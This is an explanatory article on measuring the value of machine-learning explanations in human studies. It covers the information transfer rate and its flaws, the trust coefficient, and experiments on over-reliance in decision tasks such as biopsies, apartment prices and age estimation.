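The accuracy and speed of people's predictions can point in opposite directions. If one explanation leads to slightly more correct predictions but takes twice as long to use, the researcher has to decide which matters more. Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, proposed combining them in one number, the information transfer rate (ITR):

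ITR = *I*(person's answers; model's outputs) / mean time per answer

Here *I* is mutual information, the number of bits one variable provides about another. Other researchers have used the correct labels instead of the model's outputs, so a general definition is the mutual information between a person's answers and reference labels, divided by the mean time per answer.

### Mutual information in a two-by-two table

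One bit is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. Suppose a classifier labels 50 of 100 film reviews positive and 50 negative, and a participant gives these answers for the same reviews:

| | Model: positive | Model: negative |
|---|---|---|
| Person: positive | 40 | 10 |
| Person: negative | 10 | 40 |

To calculate the mutual information, divide each count by 100 to get a probability. Then compare it with the probability that the cell would have if the answers and outputs were unrelated, which is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for every cell here. The formula, with *a* for the person's answer and *m* for the model's output, is:

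*I* = sum over all cells of *p*(*a*, *m*) × log₂[*p*(*a*, *m*) / (*p*(*a*) × *p*(*m*))]

The two cells where the person and the model agree contribute 0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.25) = 0.271 bits each. The other two contribute 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.25) = −0.132 bits each. The total is 0.278 bits per review. If the person took 8 seconds per review, their ITR is 0.035 bits per second (bit/s). If each cell held 25 reviews, the total would be 0 bits, because the person's answer would give no information about the model's output. Perfect agreement would give 1 bit.

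When both labels are equally common and both kinds of disagreement are too, the sum depends only on *p*, the share of answers that match:

*I* = *p* log₂(2*p*) + (1 − *p*) log₂[2(1 − *p*)]

Information rises faster as agreement approaches 100%. Agreement of 80% gives 0.28 bits, 90% gives 0.53 bits, and 100% gives 1 bit, so going from 90% to 100% adds more information than going from 50% to 80%.

### Earlier uses of the rate

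Information transfer rate (ITR) comes from communications engineering. According to *The Study of Influence of Sound on Visual ERP-Based Brain Computer Interface* (2020), Wolpaw and colleagues brought it into research on brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into commands. One such system lets a paralysed person type by looking at a letter in a grid while groups of letters flash. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's response when the chosen letter lights up. Because the signal is noisy, more flashes make the system more accurate but slower. Researchers wanted one number that accounted for both speed and accuracy.

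Wolpaw's formula for the information in one selection, where *N* is the number of characters in the grid and *P* is the accuracy, is:

*B* = log₂*N* + *P* log₂*P* + (1 − *P*) log₂[(1 − *P*) / (*N* − 1)]

With two characters, Wolpaw's formula is the same as the formula for balanced film reviews. *Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces* (2026) uses both versions, with the two-way one comparing each pixel of a drawing with the intended image. The formula conveniently needs only the accuracy, but it assumes that all characters are equally likely and that each wrong character is equally likely to be chosen by mistake. *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication* (2013) warns that results can be unexpected when these assumptions fail.

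They fail for English text, in which some letters are far more common than others. Speier, Arnold and Pouratian (2013), in *Evaluating True BCI Communication Rate through Mutual Information and Language Models*, proposed alternatives that use letter frequencies and recalculated the results of 11 published studies with ten metrics. In six of the studies, the results depended on the metric. Researchers still use ITR for spelling systems, as in *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models* (2026).

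Psychologists have also long measured how many bits per second people process when they choose between alternatives. In *Using Information Theory to Measure Psychophysical Performance*, Stone (2021) had five people look at an upright face and an upside-down one and say which was wider. On average, their responses carried 1.62 bits about the difference in width and their decisions took 0.632 seconds, or 2.56 bit/s. Stone counted the response time as part of the response, since a slow answer suggests that the two widths were close, whereas ITR uses time only in the denominator.

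Schmidt and Biessmann built on two studies, from 2011 and 2016, that measured how quickly and accurately people could reproduce a model's decisions. They reasoned that a good explanation should be easy to understand intuitively, and that faster and more accurate decisions are a sign of intuitive understanding. They cite none of the work on brain-computer interfaces described above.

### Books and film reviews

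Schmidt and Biessmann tested the measure with two classifiers, both logistic regressions on word counts. One sorted product descriptions of books into nine categories with about 86% accuracy, and the other sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 87% accuracy.

They collected nine answers per text from different workers on Mechanical Turk. For each answer, they randomly showed the worker the plain text, the text with three words highlighted by LIME, or the text with three words highlighted by a method they call COVAR. COVAR measures how strongly each word goes together with each output across a large set of texts, then highlights the words in the current text that go together most strongly with the predicted label. The timer started when the worker clicked a button that revealed the text.

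The workers had to choose the correct category or sentiment. They never saw the model's output and were not told that a model was involved. In the table, accuracy is how often their answers matched the correct label.

| | No highlights | LIME | COVAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews: accuracy | 78.0% | 81.7% | 84.5% |
| Reviews: mean time | 8.91 s | 7.18 s | 6.66 s |
| Reviews: ITR with the model's outputs | 0.020 bit/s | 0.045 bit/s | 0.072 bit/s |
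| Reviews: ITR with the correct labels | 0.028 bit/s | 0.047 bit/s | 0.060 bit/s |
| Books: accuracy | 61.7% | 64.5% | 65.9% |
| Books: mean time | 8.67 s | 8.10 s | 8.12 s |
| Books: ITR with the model's outputs | 0.156 bit/s | 0.179 bit/s | 0.189 bit/s |
| Books: ITR with the correct labels | 0.165 bit/s | 0.187 bit/s | 0.197 bit/s |

Highlights made workers faster and more accurate on both tasks, and COVAR had the highest ITR throughout. Each worker saw a randomly chosen version, so the highlights caused these improvements. In a separate experiment on books, Schmidt and Biessmann highlighted random words, and ITR was 4.5% lower than without highlights. The improvement therefore depended on which words were highlighted.

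The rates for books are several times higher than those for reviews, although workers made many more mistakes on books. A correct choice carries up to 3.17 bits when there are nine categories, but at most 1 bit when there are two. Schmidt and Biessmann hoped that measuring in bits per second would make results easier to compare across tasks, but a researcher who compared these rates directly might conclude that people understood the book classifier far better.

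### Speed and information

The results for reviews can be checked by hand. Without highlights, workers were right 78% of the time and took 8.91 seconds per review. If the labels and mistakes are balanced, this gives 0.240 bits per review, or 0.027 bit/s, compared with the reported 0.028. The gap arises because workers made more mistakes on negative reviews than on positive ones, and for the same accuracy and speed, the transfer rate is slightly higher when mistakes are uneven. Using the separate accuracies for positive and negative reviews gives 0.252 bits per review and the reported 0.028 bit/s. The same calculation for COVAR gives 0.398 bits per review and 0.060 bit/s, which also matches the reported figure.

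ITR with the correct labels therefore slightly more than doubled, and the increase has two parts:

- Speed: 8.91 / 6.66 = 1.34 times as many answers per second.
- Information: 0.398 / 0.252 = 1.58 times as many bits per answer.

Multiplying these gives 2.1. Schmidt and Biessmann call this a more than twofold increase in productivity, which is true if productivity means bits per second. An employer would be more likely to count correct labels. At the average pace for each condition, a worker would produce about 315 correct labels an hour without highlights and about 457 with COVAR, an increase of 45%. This is still a large improvement, but it looks larger in ITR because raising accuracy from 78% to 84.5% increases the information per label by more than half.

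Reporting the two parts separately also shows how an explanation helped. ITR would double if an explanation made people twice as fast without changing their accuracy, or if it doubled the information in each answer without saving any time. A developer might want the first for sorting film reviews and the second for reading X-rays.

### The trust coefficient

Schmidt and Biessmann also wanted to detect over-reliance, so they divided one ITR by the other:

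trust coefficient = ITR with the model's outputs / ITR with the correct labels

A coefficient above 1 means that people's answers carry more information about the model's outputs than about the correct labels. For film reviews, the coefficient was 0.713 without highlights, 0.961 with LIME and 1.215 with COVAR. Schmidt and Biessmann concluded that COVAR's highlights biased workers towards the model's answers even when those answers were wrong. For books, the coefficient was just below 1 in all three conditions.

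They say that the coefficient captures how much time people spend on their decisions as well as how often they agree with the model. But both rates come from the same answers, so they have the same mean time *t*, which cancels:

(*I*(answers; outputs) / *t*) / (*I*(answers; labels) / *t*) = *I*(answers; outputs) / *I*(answers; labels)

If every worker had taken twice as long, both rates would have halved and the coefficient would have stayed at 1.215. Schmidt and Biessmann wanted the coefficient to be low when sceptical people slow down over a doubtful case. To detect that slowdown, a researcher would have to compare response times on reviews the model got wrong with those on reviews it got right.

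It is easier to see what the coefficient does measure when there are only two labels. If the model is wrong, a worker must give either the model's answer or the correct one. The difference between the worker's agreement with the model and their accuracy is therefore:

share of outputs that are wrong × (share of wrong outputs matched − share of wrong outputs not matched)

This is positive when workers give the model's answer in more than half of the cases where the model is wrong. With balanced labels and mistakes, a coefficient above 1 means the same thing. LIME's coefficient of 0.961 therefore implies that workers who saw its highlights gave the same wrong answer as the model almost half the time, although Schmidt and Biessmann write that these workers did not tend to copy the model's mistakes.

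The published rates allow a rough estimate for the other groups, assuming that the model was right on 87% of the reviews in the experiment. Workers without highlights gave the model's answer on about a third of the reviews it got wrong. Workers shown COVAR highlights did so on more than 60%. The increase is good evidence that the highlights misled people. But the workers without highlights never saw the model's outputs or explanations, so they can't have been following it. Some reviews, such as sarcastic ones, probably mislead both people and word-counting classifiers. So a coefficient above 1 could arise without any trust, and it has to be compared with the value for people who saw no explanation.

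"Trust" is also an odd word to use for this experiment, because the workers didn't know there was a model. At most, they trusted the highlights to mark the important words.

The coefficient for random highlights on books, 0.673, was the lowest of all and is hard to explain. If ITR with the model's outputs was 4.5% below the 0.156 for plain text, it was 0.149. Dividing that by 0.673 gives an ITR of 0.221 with the correct categories. This is higher than for either real explanation, which makes no sense if random highlights hinder people. The separate experiment may have had different workers or a different baseline, but Schmidt and Biessmann don't give the underlying rates.

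### When people can see the output

In a follow-up, *Calibrating Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Schmidt and Biessmann studied over-reliance more directly by showing people what the model had predicted. They asked 248 workers on Mechanical Turk to label the same 50 film reviews. The classifier was again a logistic regression, and they chose the reviews so that it was right on 80% of them. One group saw only the reviews, a second also saw the model's predictions with three words highlighted by COVAR, and a third saw all of this plus the model's confidence.

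Workers who saw the output agreed with the model more often, but they were no more accurate. The extra information had no significant effect when the model was right, but when it was wrong, workers agreed with it more and answered correctly less often. This time Schmidt and Biessmann reported agreement instead of ITR, although they had recorded how long each answer took. Agreement with wrong outputs measures over-reliance more directly than the trust coefficient does.

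A likely reason accuracy rose in 2019 but not in 2020 is that the first classifier was more accurate than the workers (87% compared with 78%), so being drawn towards its answers improved theirs. In the follow-up, the model's accuracy was 80%, close to the 75% to 80% that people typically achieve on such reviews. Following a model more closely doesn't help someone who is already about as accurate as the model. The gain in ITR in the first experiment may therefore be due as much to the quality of the classifier as to the quality of the explanations.

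Schmidt and Biessmann also split the reviews at the median of the model's uncertainty. Workers who saw the model's output and highlights were more accurate than those who saw only the text when the model was relatively certain, but less accurate when it was not. A developer could use the model's uncertainty to decide when to show an output, since it is available for every new review, whereas nobody knows in advance which outputs are wrong.

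The follow-up also tested whether personality affects over-reliance. Before labelling reviews, workers repeatedly chose between a guaranteed $0.25 and a lottery that paid between $0.25 and $6.25. In half of the choices, part of the odds was hidden. From these choices, Schmidt and Biessmann classified 148 workers as averse to risk and 100 as tolerant of it. Seeing the model's output increased agreement with it most among the risk-averse workers, though the increase was somewhat smaller when they also saw the model's confidence. Tolerance of hidden odds made no significant difference. The workers' attitudes to risk weren't randomly assigned, so something else correlated with risk aversion could explain the result.

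Workers saw the output and the highlights together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. People might have followed the output just as often without the highlights. A group that saw only the output would have settled this.

Schmidt and Biessmann studied the question again with Timm Teubner in *Transparency and trust in artificial intelligence systems* (2020). According to their summary, *Do we trust AI more if it's more transparent?*, people made up to six times as many mistakes by following wrong predictions as by ignoring correct ones.

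### Understanding the task or the model

People can score a high ITR with the model's outputs by being good at the task, although the score is meant to show how well they understand the model. If a classifier is right 90% of the time on balanced reviews and makes equally many mistakes in each direction, someone who always gives the correct sentiment will match its output 90% of the time, which transfers 0.53 bits per review. They could do this from the plain text alone, without knowing anything about the classifier.

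If they take 5 seconds per review, their ITR is 0.106 bit/s, higher than any of the rates for reviews in the 2019 experiment. Suppose someone else has studied the classifier and predicts every output correctly, including its mistakes, but needs 10 seconds per review. This person transfers 1 bit per review and scores 0.100 bit/s, which is lower than the score of the first person, who knows nothing about the model.

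Prediction tasks have the same weakness when a model is usually right, but their participants are at least trying to predict the model, whereas Schmidt and Biessmann's workers were trying to give the correct answer. The workers' ITR could rise if they learned something about the classifier from the highlights, or if the highlights just helped them find the words that express an opinion. The second explanation is more likely, since they didn't know there was a classifier.

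A highlight can raise ITR without being faithful. COVAR scores a word by how strongly it is associated with the output, even if the model gives the word no weight. Suppose most reviews of Spielberg's films are full of praise. For the name classifier, which looks only for "Spielberg", the word "masterpiece" would then be associated with the output "positive", and COVAR might highlight it. Workers who saw the highlight would quickly answer "positive", which would usually match the classifier's output, so ITR would rise. Highlighting "Spielberg" would be more faithful but would probably help workers less.

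Schmidt and Biessmann could have checked the highlights' fidelity by counting how many of the highlighted words were among those that contributed most to the output, since anyone can read the weights of a logistic regression. They report no such check, and fidelity was not what they set out to measure. In their summary of earlier work, they describe a consensus that "good model explanations overlap with human intuitions". An explanation that contradicted people's intuitions because the model was strange would slow people down and lower their ITR, so explanations that agree with what people already believe score higher.

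The random highlights don't rule this out, because random words are neither faithful nor helpful for judging a review. A better control would highlight words that people had marked as expressing an opinion, without using the classifier. If those highlights raised ITR as much as COVAR's did, COVAR's increase would be weak evidence that it explains the model.

### Opposite answers and hasty ones

Mutual information doesn't distinguish agreement from disagreement. Someone who always predicts the opposite of the model's output transfers 1 bit per review, as much as someone who always agrees, and 20% agreement scores the same 0.278 bits as 80%. This makes sense for a communication channel, because a receiver who knows that every signal is reversed can reverse it back. In a study of explanations, however, a misleading explanation can look like a good one. If people guess without an explanation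 and agree with the model half the time, they transfer nothing. If a bad explanation then leads them to make the wrong prediction 80% of the time, their ITR goes up.

This probably didn't affect the 2019 results, since the workers were right far more often than not. It would matter in a test with many inputs that the model gets wrong, such as Hase and Bansal's. Reporting plain agreement next to ITR is enough to reveal the problem. With more than two labels, any consistent mix-up has the same effect, so someone who always swaps two book categories loses no information.

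ITR can also reward haste. Suppose a careful reader matches the model's output 90% of the time and takes 10 seconds per review, while a hasty one matches it 75% of the time and takes 3 seconds. The careful reader scores 0.053 bit/s and the hasty one 0.063 bit/s, despite making two and a half times as many mistakes. Stone argues that a measure that uses both responses and response times is immune to differences in how people trade speed for accuracy. ITR isn't immune, even though it divides by the mean time, because a person could raise or lower their score by hurrying.

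*Comparison metrics and power trade-offs for BCI motor decoding circuit design* (2025) compared brain-computer interfaces that decode intended movements. It found that ITR correlated almost perfectly (0.97) with the number of classes per second, a measure of speed, and that accuracy had only a marginal influence. It proposes setting a minimum accuracy and comparing rates only among the systems that reach it. Researchers could do the same when comparing explanations.

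Speier and colleagues describe an even stranger case, in which two people produce the same error-free text, but the slower typist has the higher ITR. Correcting a typing error takes extra selections to delete and replace the character. ITR counts these selections as transmitted information, which can outweigh the penalty for the error.

ITR doesn't account for how harmful a mistake is, either. The hasty reader may be the better choice for sorting film reviews but a terrible one for sorting biopsies, where mistakes do more harm. Measures based on decision theory do account for this, but they require the researcher to specify how bad each kind of mistake is.

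### Small samples

Researchers usually estimate mutual information by putting the observed frequencies straight into the formula. *Estimating the Mutual Information between Two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples* (2019) explains that this typically gives too high a result unless there are many observations for every combination of values. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* (2018) attributes this to the fact that mutual information can't be negative, so when the true value is zero, chance variation in the data can only push the estimate up.

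A tiny example makes the size of the effect clear. Someone flips a coin to label four reviews, two of which the model calls positive and two negative. There are 16 equally likely sets of answers:

- In 2 of them, the answers match the model's outputs perfectly or are exactly reversed, which gives 1 bit.
- In 8, the estimate is 0.311 bits.
- In 6, it is 0.

The average is 0.28 bits per review, the same as for the participant who agreed with the classifier on 80 of 100 reviews. The true value is zero, because coin flips don't depend on the model.

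The inflation shrinks quickly with more data. For two labels and *n* answers, it is roughly 1 / (2*n* ln 2) bits when the two variables are unrelated, or about 0.014 bits for 50 reviews. Schmidt and Biessmann had about 3,000 answers per condition for film reviews, so the effect on their figures should be negligible if they pooled all the answers. The inflation matters more when researchers calculate ITR separately for each participant, or when people know little about the answer and the true value is small. It also grows with the number of categories, as *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* (2026) confirms in simulations. Nine book categories make a table with 81 cells, so 50 answers would leave at least 31 of them empty.

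Comparing two explanations partly solves the problem, since the inflation affects both, though not equally if one group answered fewer questions. A researcher can estimate the inflation by shuffling a participant's answers many times, which removes any real connection with the model, and calculating the mutual information after each shuffle.

### Different labels, clocks and logarithms

Papers that report ITR don't always measure the same thing. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) used the correct labels in place of the model's outputs. Their classifiers were versions of BERT that were right more than 90% of the time, so they considered predicting the model almost the same as giving the correct answer. They also thought that accuracy mattered more in practice, where explanations often help people label data.

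The experiment tested whether it is better to highlight individual words or whole sentences. Participants recruited through Toloka, a site for paid online tasks, labelled either 50 film reviews or 50 Wikipedia articles. They classified the articles as promotional or neutral. Highlights covered a tenth of the text.

| | No highlights | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews: accuracy | 87% | 80% | 84% |
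| Reviews: reported ITR | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| Wikipedia: accuracy | 62% | 61% | 65% |
| Wikipedia: reported ITR | 0.0014 | 0.0007 | 0.0018 |

This time, highlighting words in film reviews made people less accurate. Highlighting sentences worked better than highlighting words on both tasks, but the differences in accuracy were not significant after Zafar and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The rates for Wikipedia articles are particularly uncertain because each group had only 12 to 15 people, and the standard deviation of their rates was about as large as the average, or larger. The expected inflation from a sample of 50 is also sizeable compared with the roughly 0.04 bits that an answer carries at 62% accuracy.

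Without highlights, people in this study were more accurate on film reviews than Schmidt and Biessmann's workers, yet their ITR with the correct labels was only a third as high (0.009 vs. 0.028), mostly because they took about 42 seconds per review instead of 9. They may have taken longer because their reviews were longer. Schmidt and Biessmann used only short reviews, of 400 to 1,000 characters, and started their timer at a click.

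The units also differ. Zafar and colleagues label their rates as bits per second, but they calculated mutual information with a function from the software library scikit-learn that uses natural logarithms, so the result is in nats. One nat is 1.44 bits. For people who saw highlighted words in film reviews, 80% accuracy at about 42 seconds per review would be 0.0067 bits per second or 0.0046 nats per second, and the reported 0.005 is closer to the figure in nats. The ranking of the three conditions is the same in either unit, but the rates can't be compared with those from 2019 without converting them.

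More recent work measures mutual information without human participants or timing. Zhu and Rudzicz (2023), in *Measuring Information in Text Explanations*, estimated how much an explanation reveals about the input and about the label, using natural logarithms. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) measures how much the five highest-scoring words reveal about which of two ways a language model behaved. It divides this by the entropy of the behaviour, which is the total uncertainty about it, so the score lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on the base of the logarithm. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the same measure. These scores show what a reader could in principle learn from an explanation, while ITR depends on what people did with it.

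### Good uses for the rate

ITR with the correct labels is a reasonable measure of how efficiently people label data if the texts, instructions and timing method stay the same. The 2019 experiment is convincing evidence that three highlighted words can help people sort film reviews, regardless of how well those words explain the classifier. The mean time and accuracy should appear next to the rate so that readers can judge for themselves how much mistakes matter.

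Like ratings, the information transfer rate (ITR) is useful for comparing different presentations of the same explanation, such as highlights and a bar chart. A higher ITR for one format means that people could use it more efficiently. In these comparisons, participants should know that there is a model and try to predict its output.

To avoid rewarding people for simply knowing the right answer, a researcher could change the formula to measure how much information a person's answers carry about the model's outputs beyond what the correct labels already reveal. The researcher would make one table for the truly positive reviews and another for the truly negative ones, calculate the mutual information in each, and average the two in proportion to the number of reviews. Someone who always gives the correct answer would score 0, because their answers never vary within a table. Someone who predicts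 every output of the balanced, 90% accurate classifier would score 0.47 bits per review. People who misread the same sarcastic reviews as the classifier would still score above 0, so the study would need a control group without explanations. It would also need enough of the model's mistakes to fill both tables.

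## Decision tasks: do explanations help people decide?

Decision tasks test whether explanations help people make good decisions, such as whether to order a biopsy or approve a loan. People usually have a decision like this to make, and they seldom need to predict a model's output because they can run the model and see it.

### Three groups and two kinds of mistake

A decision study needs three groups, and the researcher should assign people to them at random. One group decides alone, another sees the model's output as advice, and a third sees the advice with an explanation. The outcome is usually the share of correct decisions, or the average error if the answer is a number.

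Advice often helps by itself, so a study without an advice-only group can't show what the explanation added. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people whether pictured meals contained more than a given percentage of fat. Participants were right 46% of the time alone, 68% with advice, and 74% with advice and an explanation. Without the advice-only group, the explanations would have seemed to add 28 percentage points, although the advice accounted for 22 of them.

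Overall accuracy can also hide two opposite effects, because people can go wrong by following bad advice (over-reliance) or by refusing good advice. Suppose a classifier advises people on 100 film reviews and is right about 80 of them. These invented figures show what an average participant does:

| | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Follows correct advice | 68 | 76 |
| Refuses correct advice | 12 | 4 |
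| Refuses wrong advice | 12 | 4 |
| Follows wrong advice | 8 | 16 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 |

The explanation makes people refuse correct advice a third as often, but follow wrong advice twice as often. These effects cancel out, so counting only correct decisions would show no effect.

The two effects cancel here only because the classifier is right 80% of the time. If people followed correct and wrong advice at the rates in the table, the explanation would raise their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.5% with a classifier that was right 90% of the time, and lower it from 75% to 65% with one that was right 60% of the time. So the same explanation can look helpful or harmful depending on which cases the researcher picks.

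### Judging the fat in a meal

Buçinca and colleagues wanted to know whether tests that are easier to run predict how well people decide. They wrote the advice and explanations themselves, for a simulated AI that gave correct advice on 75% of 24 meals. One kind of explanation showed four meals that the AI supposedly considered similar. The other listed the ingredients it had supposedly recognised, and in one case the list had avocados and bacon in place of apples and beets.

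In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. In another, 102 people made their own decisions, 65 of them with explanations. Everyone who saw explanations saw both kinds.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Prediction task: people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Decision task: people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
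| Decision task: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction task showed no difference between the explanations, but when people made decisions, they caught many more of the AI's mistakes with similar meals than with lists of ingredients. They still preferred the lists and trusted them more, so their ratings were also a poor guide to which explanation helped them spot errors.

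Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks disagree because predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation. People who only have to decide about the meal can save effort by accepting the advice. When the researchers asked 11 more people to think aloud while deciding, 8 preferred the similar meals, as most people in the prediction task had. This fits the idea that attention made the difference. But people in the prediction task also saw the true fat content of each meal, so attention was not the only difference between the tasks.

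The evidence for the gain from 68% to 74% is weaker than its p-value of 0.02 suggests. Only 19 people saw advice without explanations, and the test appears to have treated all 2,016 answers as independent, although each person gave 24. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so they provide less evidence than independent answers would. However, the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Their comparison of the two kinds of explanation doesn't have this problem, because they compared each person with themselves.

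### A model no better than its users

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in each of eight earlier studies of explanations, the model would have done better alone than people did with its help. In Lai and Tan's 2019 study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the model's help, while the model alone was right 87% of the time. As in Schmidt and Biessmann's 2019 experiment, people could improve just by moving towards the model's answers.

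Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people. Participants judged 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews, or answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. The models were versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. About 100 people took part in each condition. Those who judged reviews could earn a bonus for high accuracy, but not by just following the model's advice.

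For beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the model was right 84% of the time. People who saw the model's advice and its confidence reached 89%, better than either. Adding highlights from LIME gave 88%. No explanation significantly improved on advice with confidence in any of the three tasks, including the phrases and arguments that one of the researchers picked or wrote by hand to stand in for the best explanations a machine might produce.

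According to the paper's abstract, explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether or not it was correct, but the detailed results are more mixed. When the model was wrong about a beer review or a logic question, people did worse if they saw an explanation of its answer. When it was wrong about a book review, they did about 5 points better with an explanation. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model's mistakes on book reviews were easy to spot, so people learned to ignore the model.

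They also tried showing evidence for both answers whenever the model's confidence was low. People then agreed less with the uncertain advice, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve. One reason may be that the model was usually right even when its confidence was low. In each set, it was right about 18 of the 25 reviews on which it was least confident, so more sceptical readers would often have rejected good advice.

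### Showing people the whole model

The explanations in these studies might have failed because they were inaccurate. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018, published in 2021), the property-price study, ruled this out by using a model simple enough to show in full. The model was a linear regression that used either two or eight facts about an apartment. It multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results, so a list of the weights is a completely faithful explanation of its predictions.

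The researchers ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its prediction, which was the same for everyone. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-fact model's weights followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-fact model's predictions. Participants would have done better to follow the model, since its average error was smaller than theirs.

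The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so it priced this apartment too high. People who were shown the model's weights could see this flaw, but they corrected the prediction less than people who weren't. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no true price. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the weights also gave estimates further from its sale price.

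Two further experiments suggest why. In one, people estimated every price before seeing the model, and those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the other, the researchers told some participants that the apartment was unusual, which almost removed the disadvantage of seeing the weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the weights, though accurate, had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, which mattered more.

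### Heatmaps on faces

If people use explanations to judge advice, a faulty explanation should make them more cautious. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) tested this in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* by asking 1,058 people to guess people's ages from photographs. The advice came from a Wide ResNet, an image network about as good at the task as people in earlier tests.

Everyone who saw a heatmap saw the same network's predictions, but the heatmaps came from three sources. One set was calculated from that network with integrated gradients. Another came from a different network trained on photographs whose background brightness revealed the person's age. The third was random and highlighted areas near the edge of the picture. The table shows the average error in years and people's ratings, from 1 to 7, of how reasonable and easy to understand the heatmaps were.

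| | Average error | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 10.0 | – |
| Prediction only | 8.4 | – |
| Prediction, heatmap from the same network | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Prediction, heatmap from the faulty network | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Prediction, random heatmap | 8.7 | 4.71 |

Predictions made people more accurate, but none of the heatmaps made a significant difference. People didn't move significantly further from the prediction when the heatmap was faulty or random, even when the prediction was bad. One participant said that the model "did a poor job recognizing face or features" but went along with it because the ages sounded right. Introducing the model as a fallible teammate called Pat reduced the error to 8.0 years, as much as the genuine heatmaps did.

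The quality of a heatmap could still have an effect. Chu and colleagues planned the study to detect differences of one year, and the errors with genuine and random heatmaps differed by only 0.7 years, in the expected direction. The results also don't rule out a moderate loss of trust in the random heatmaps. But they make it unlikely that people relied heavily on the heatmaps to check the advice.

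### Results across hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each result was expressed as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, where 0.5 is conventionally a medium effect. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

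The most important factor was whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but adding a person to a better AI made the results worse than the AI's alone (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments with the same design, the AI was always 73% accurate. People reached 81% alone on bird photographs and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews they reached 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so the AI would have done better without them. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust advice.

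About half of the experiments provided explanations, which made no significant difference on average. This comparison is between experiments that also differed in their tasks, models and participants, so the average could have hidden an effect in some settings. But the result agrees with what Bansal and colleagues found by random assignment. The researchers suggested that the field pay less attention to explanations.

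Newer evidence complicates this advice. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). This time, the gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

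That result is still weak evidence. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and didn't correct it for the number of factors they tested. Eligible papers had to report how people did alone and with AI, but they didn't need a group that got the AI's advice without an explanation. The gain could come from something else the experiments with explanations had in common, such as better AI systems. Explanations from language models may also help more than highlights did, because a written explanation can contain facts the reader didn't know. Only experiments that randomly add or remove the explanation could settle this.

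### Putting a value on an explanation

When explanations don't help people in an experiment, a developer can't easily tell what to fix, because the explanations may have contained nothing useful or people may have overlooked the useful information. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory to distinguish these cases. They assign a score to each combination of decision and outcome, then compare what people achieve with what an ideal agent could achieve using the same information.

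Pay-offs determine when information is worth having. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an umbrella. The pay-off is −100 for getting caught in the rain without one and −50 for carrying one on a dry day, so taking the umbrella is the better choice whenever the chance of rain is above a third. A forecast that raises the estimated chance from 50% to 90% is informative but has no value here, because the person would take the umbrella either way.

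Guo, Ustun and Hullman apply the method to biopsies. In their calculation, a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while skipping it scores 0.5. A biopsy is therefore worthwhile when the chance of disease is above 50%. The patients and heatmaps in the rest of this example are invented. Suppose 40 of 100 patients are ill.

- With no information about individual patients, the best policy is to skip every biopsy, which scores 0.50 on average.
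- An ideal reader of the scans would pick out 40 patients, 36 of them ill. The average score is (36 × 1 + 60 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.66.
- Real doctors, with the scans and a model's advice, also choose 40 patients, but only 28 of them are ill. Their average score is (28 × 1 + 60 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.58.

The difference between the ideal reader and a reader with no information is 0.16. Guo and colleagues call this the theoretic value of explanation, although it is the same for every explanation. It is the most anyone could gain from the scans, so a value near zero would mean that the task was poorly suited to testing explanations.

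A program calculates the explanation from the scan and the model's output, so the explanation can't contain any information about the patient that the scan lacks. An ideal reader would therefore not need it, and it can help people only because they don't extract everything from what they see.

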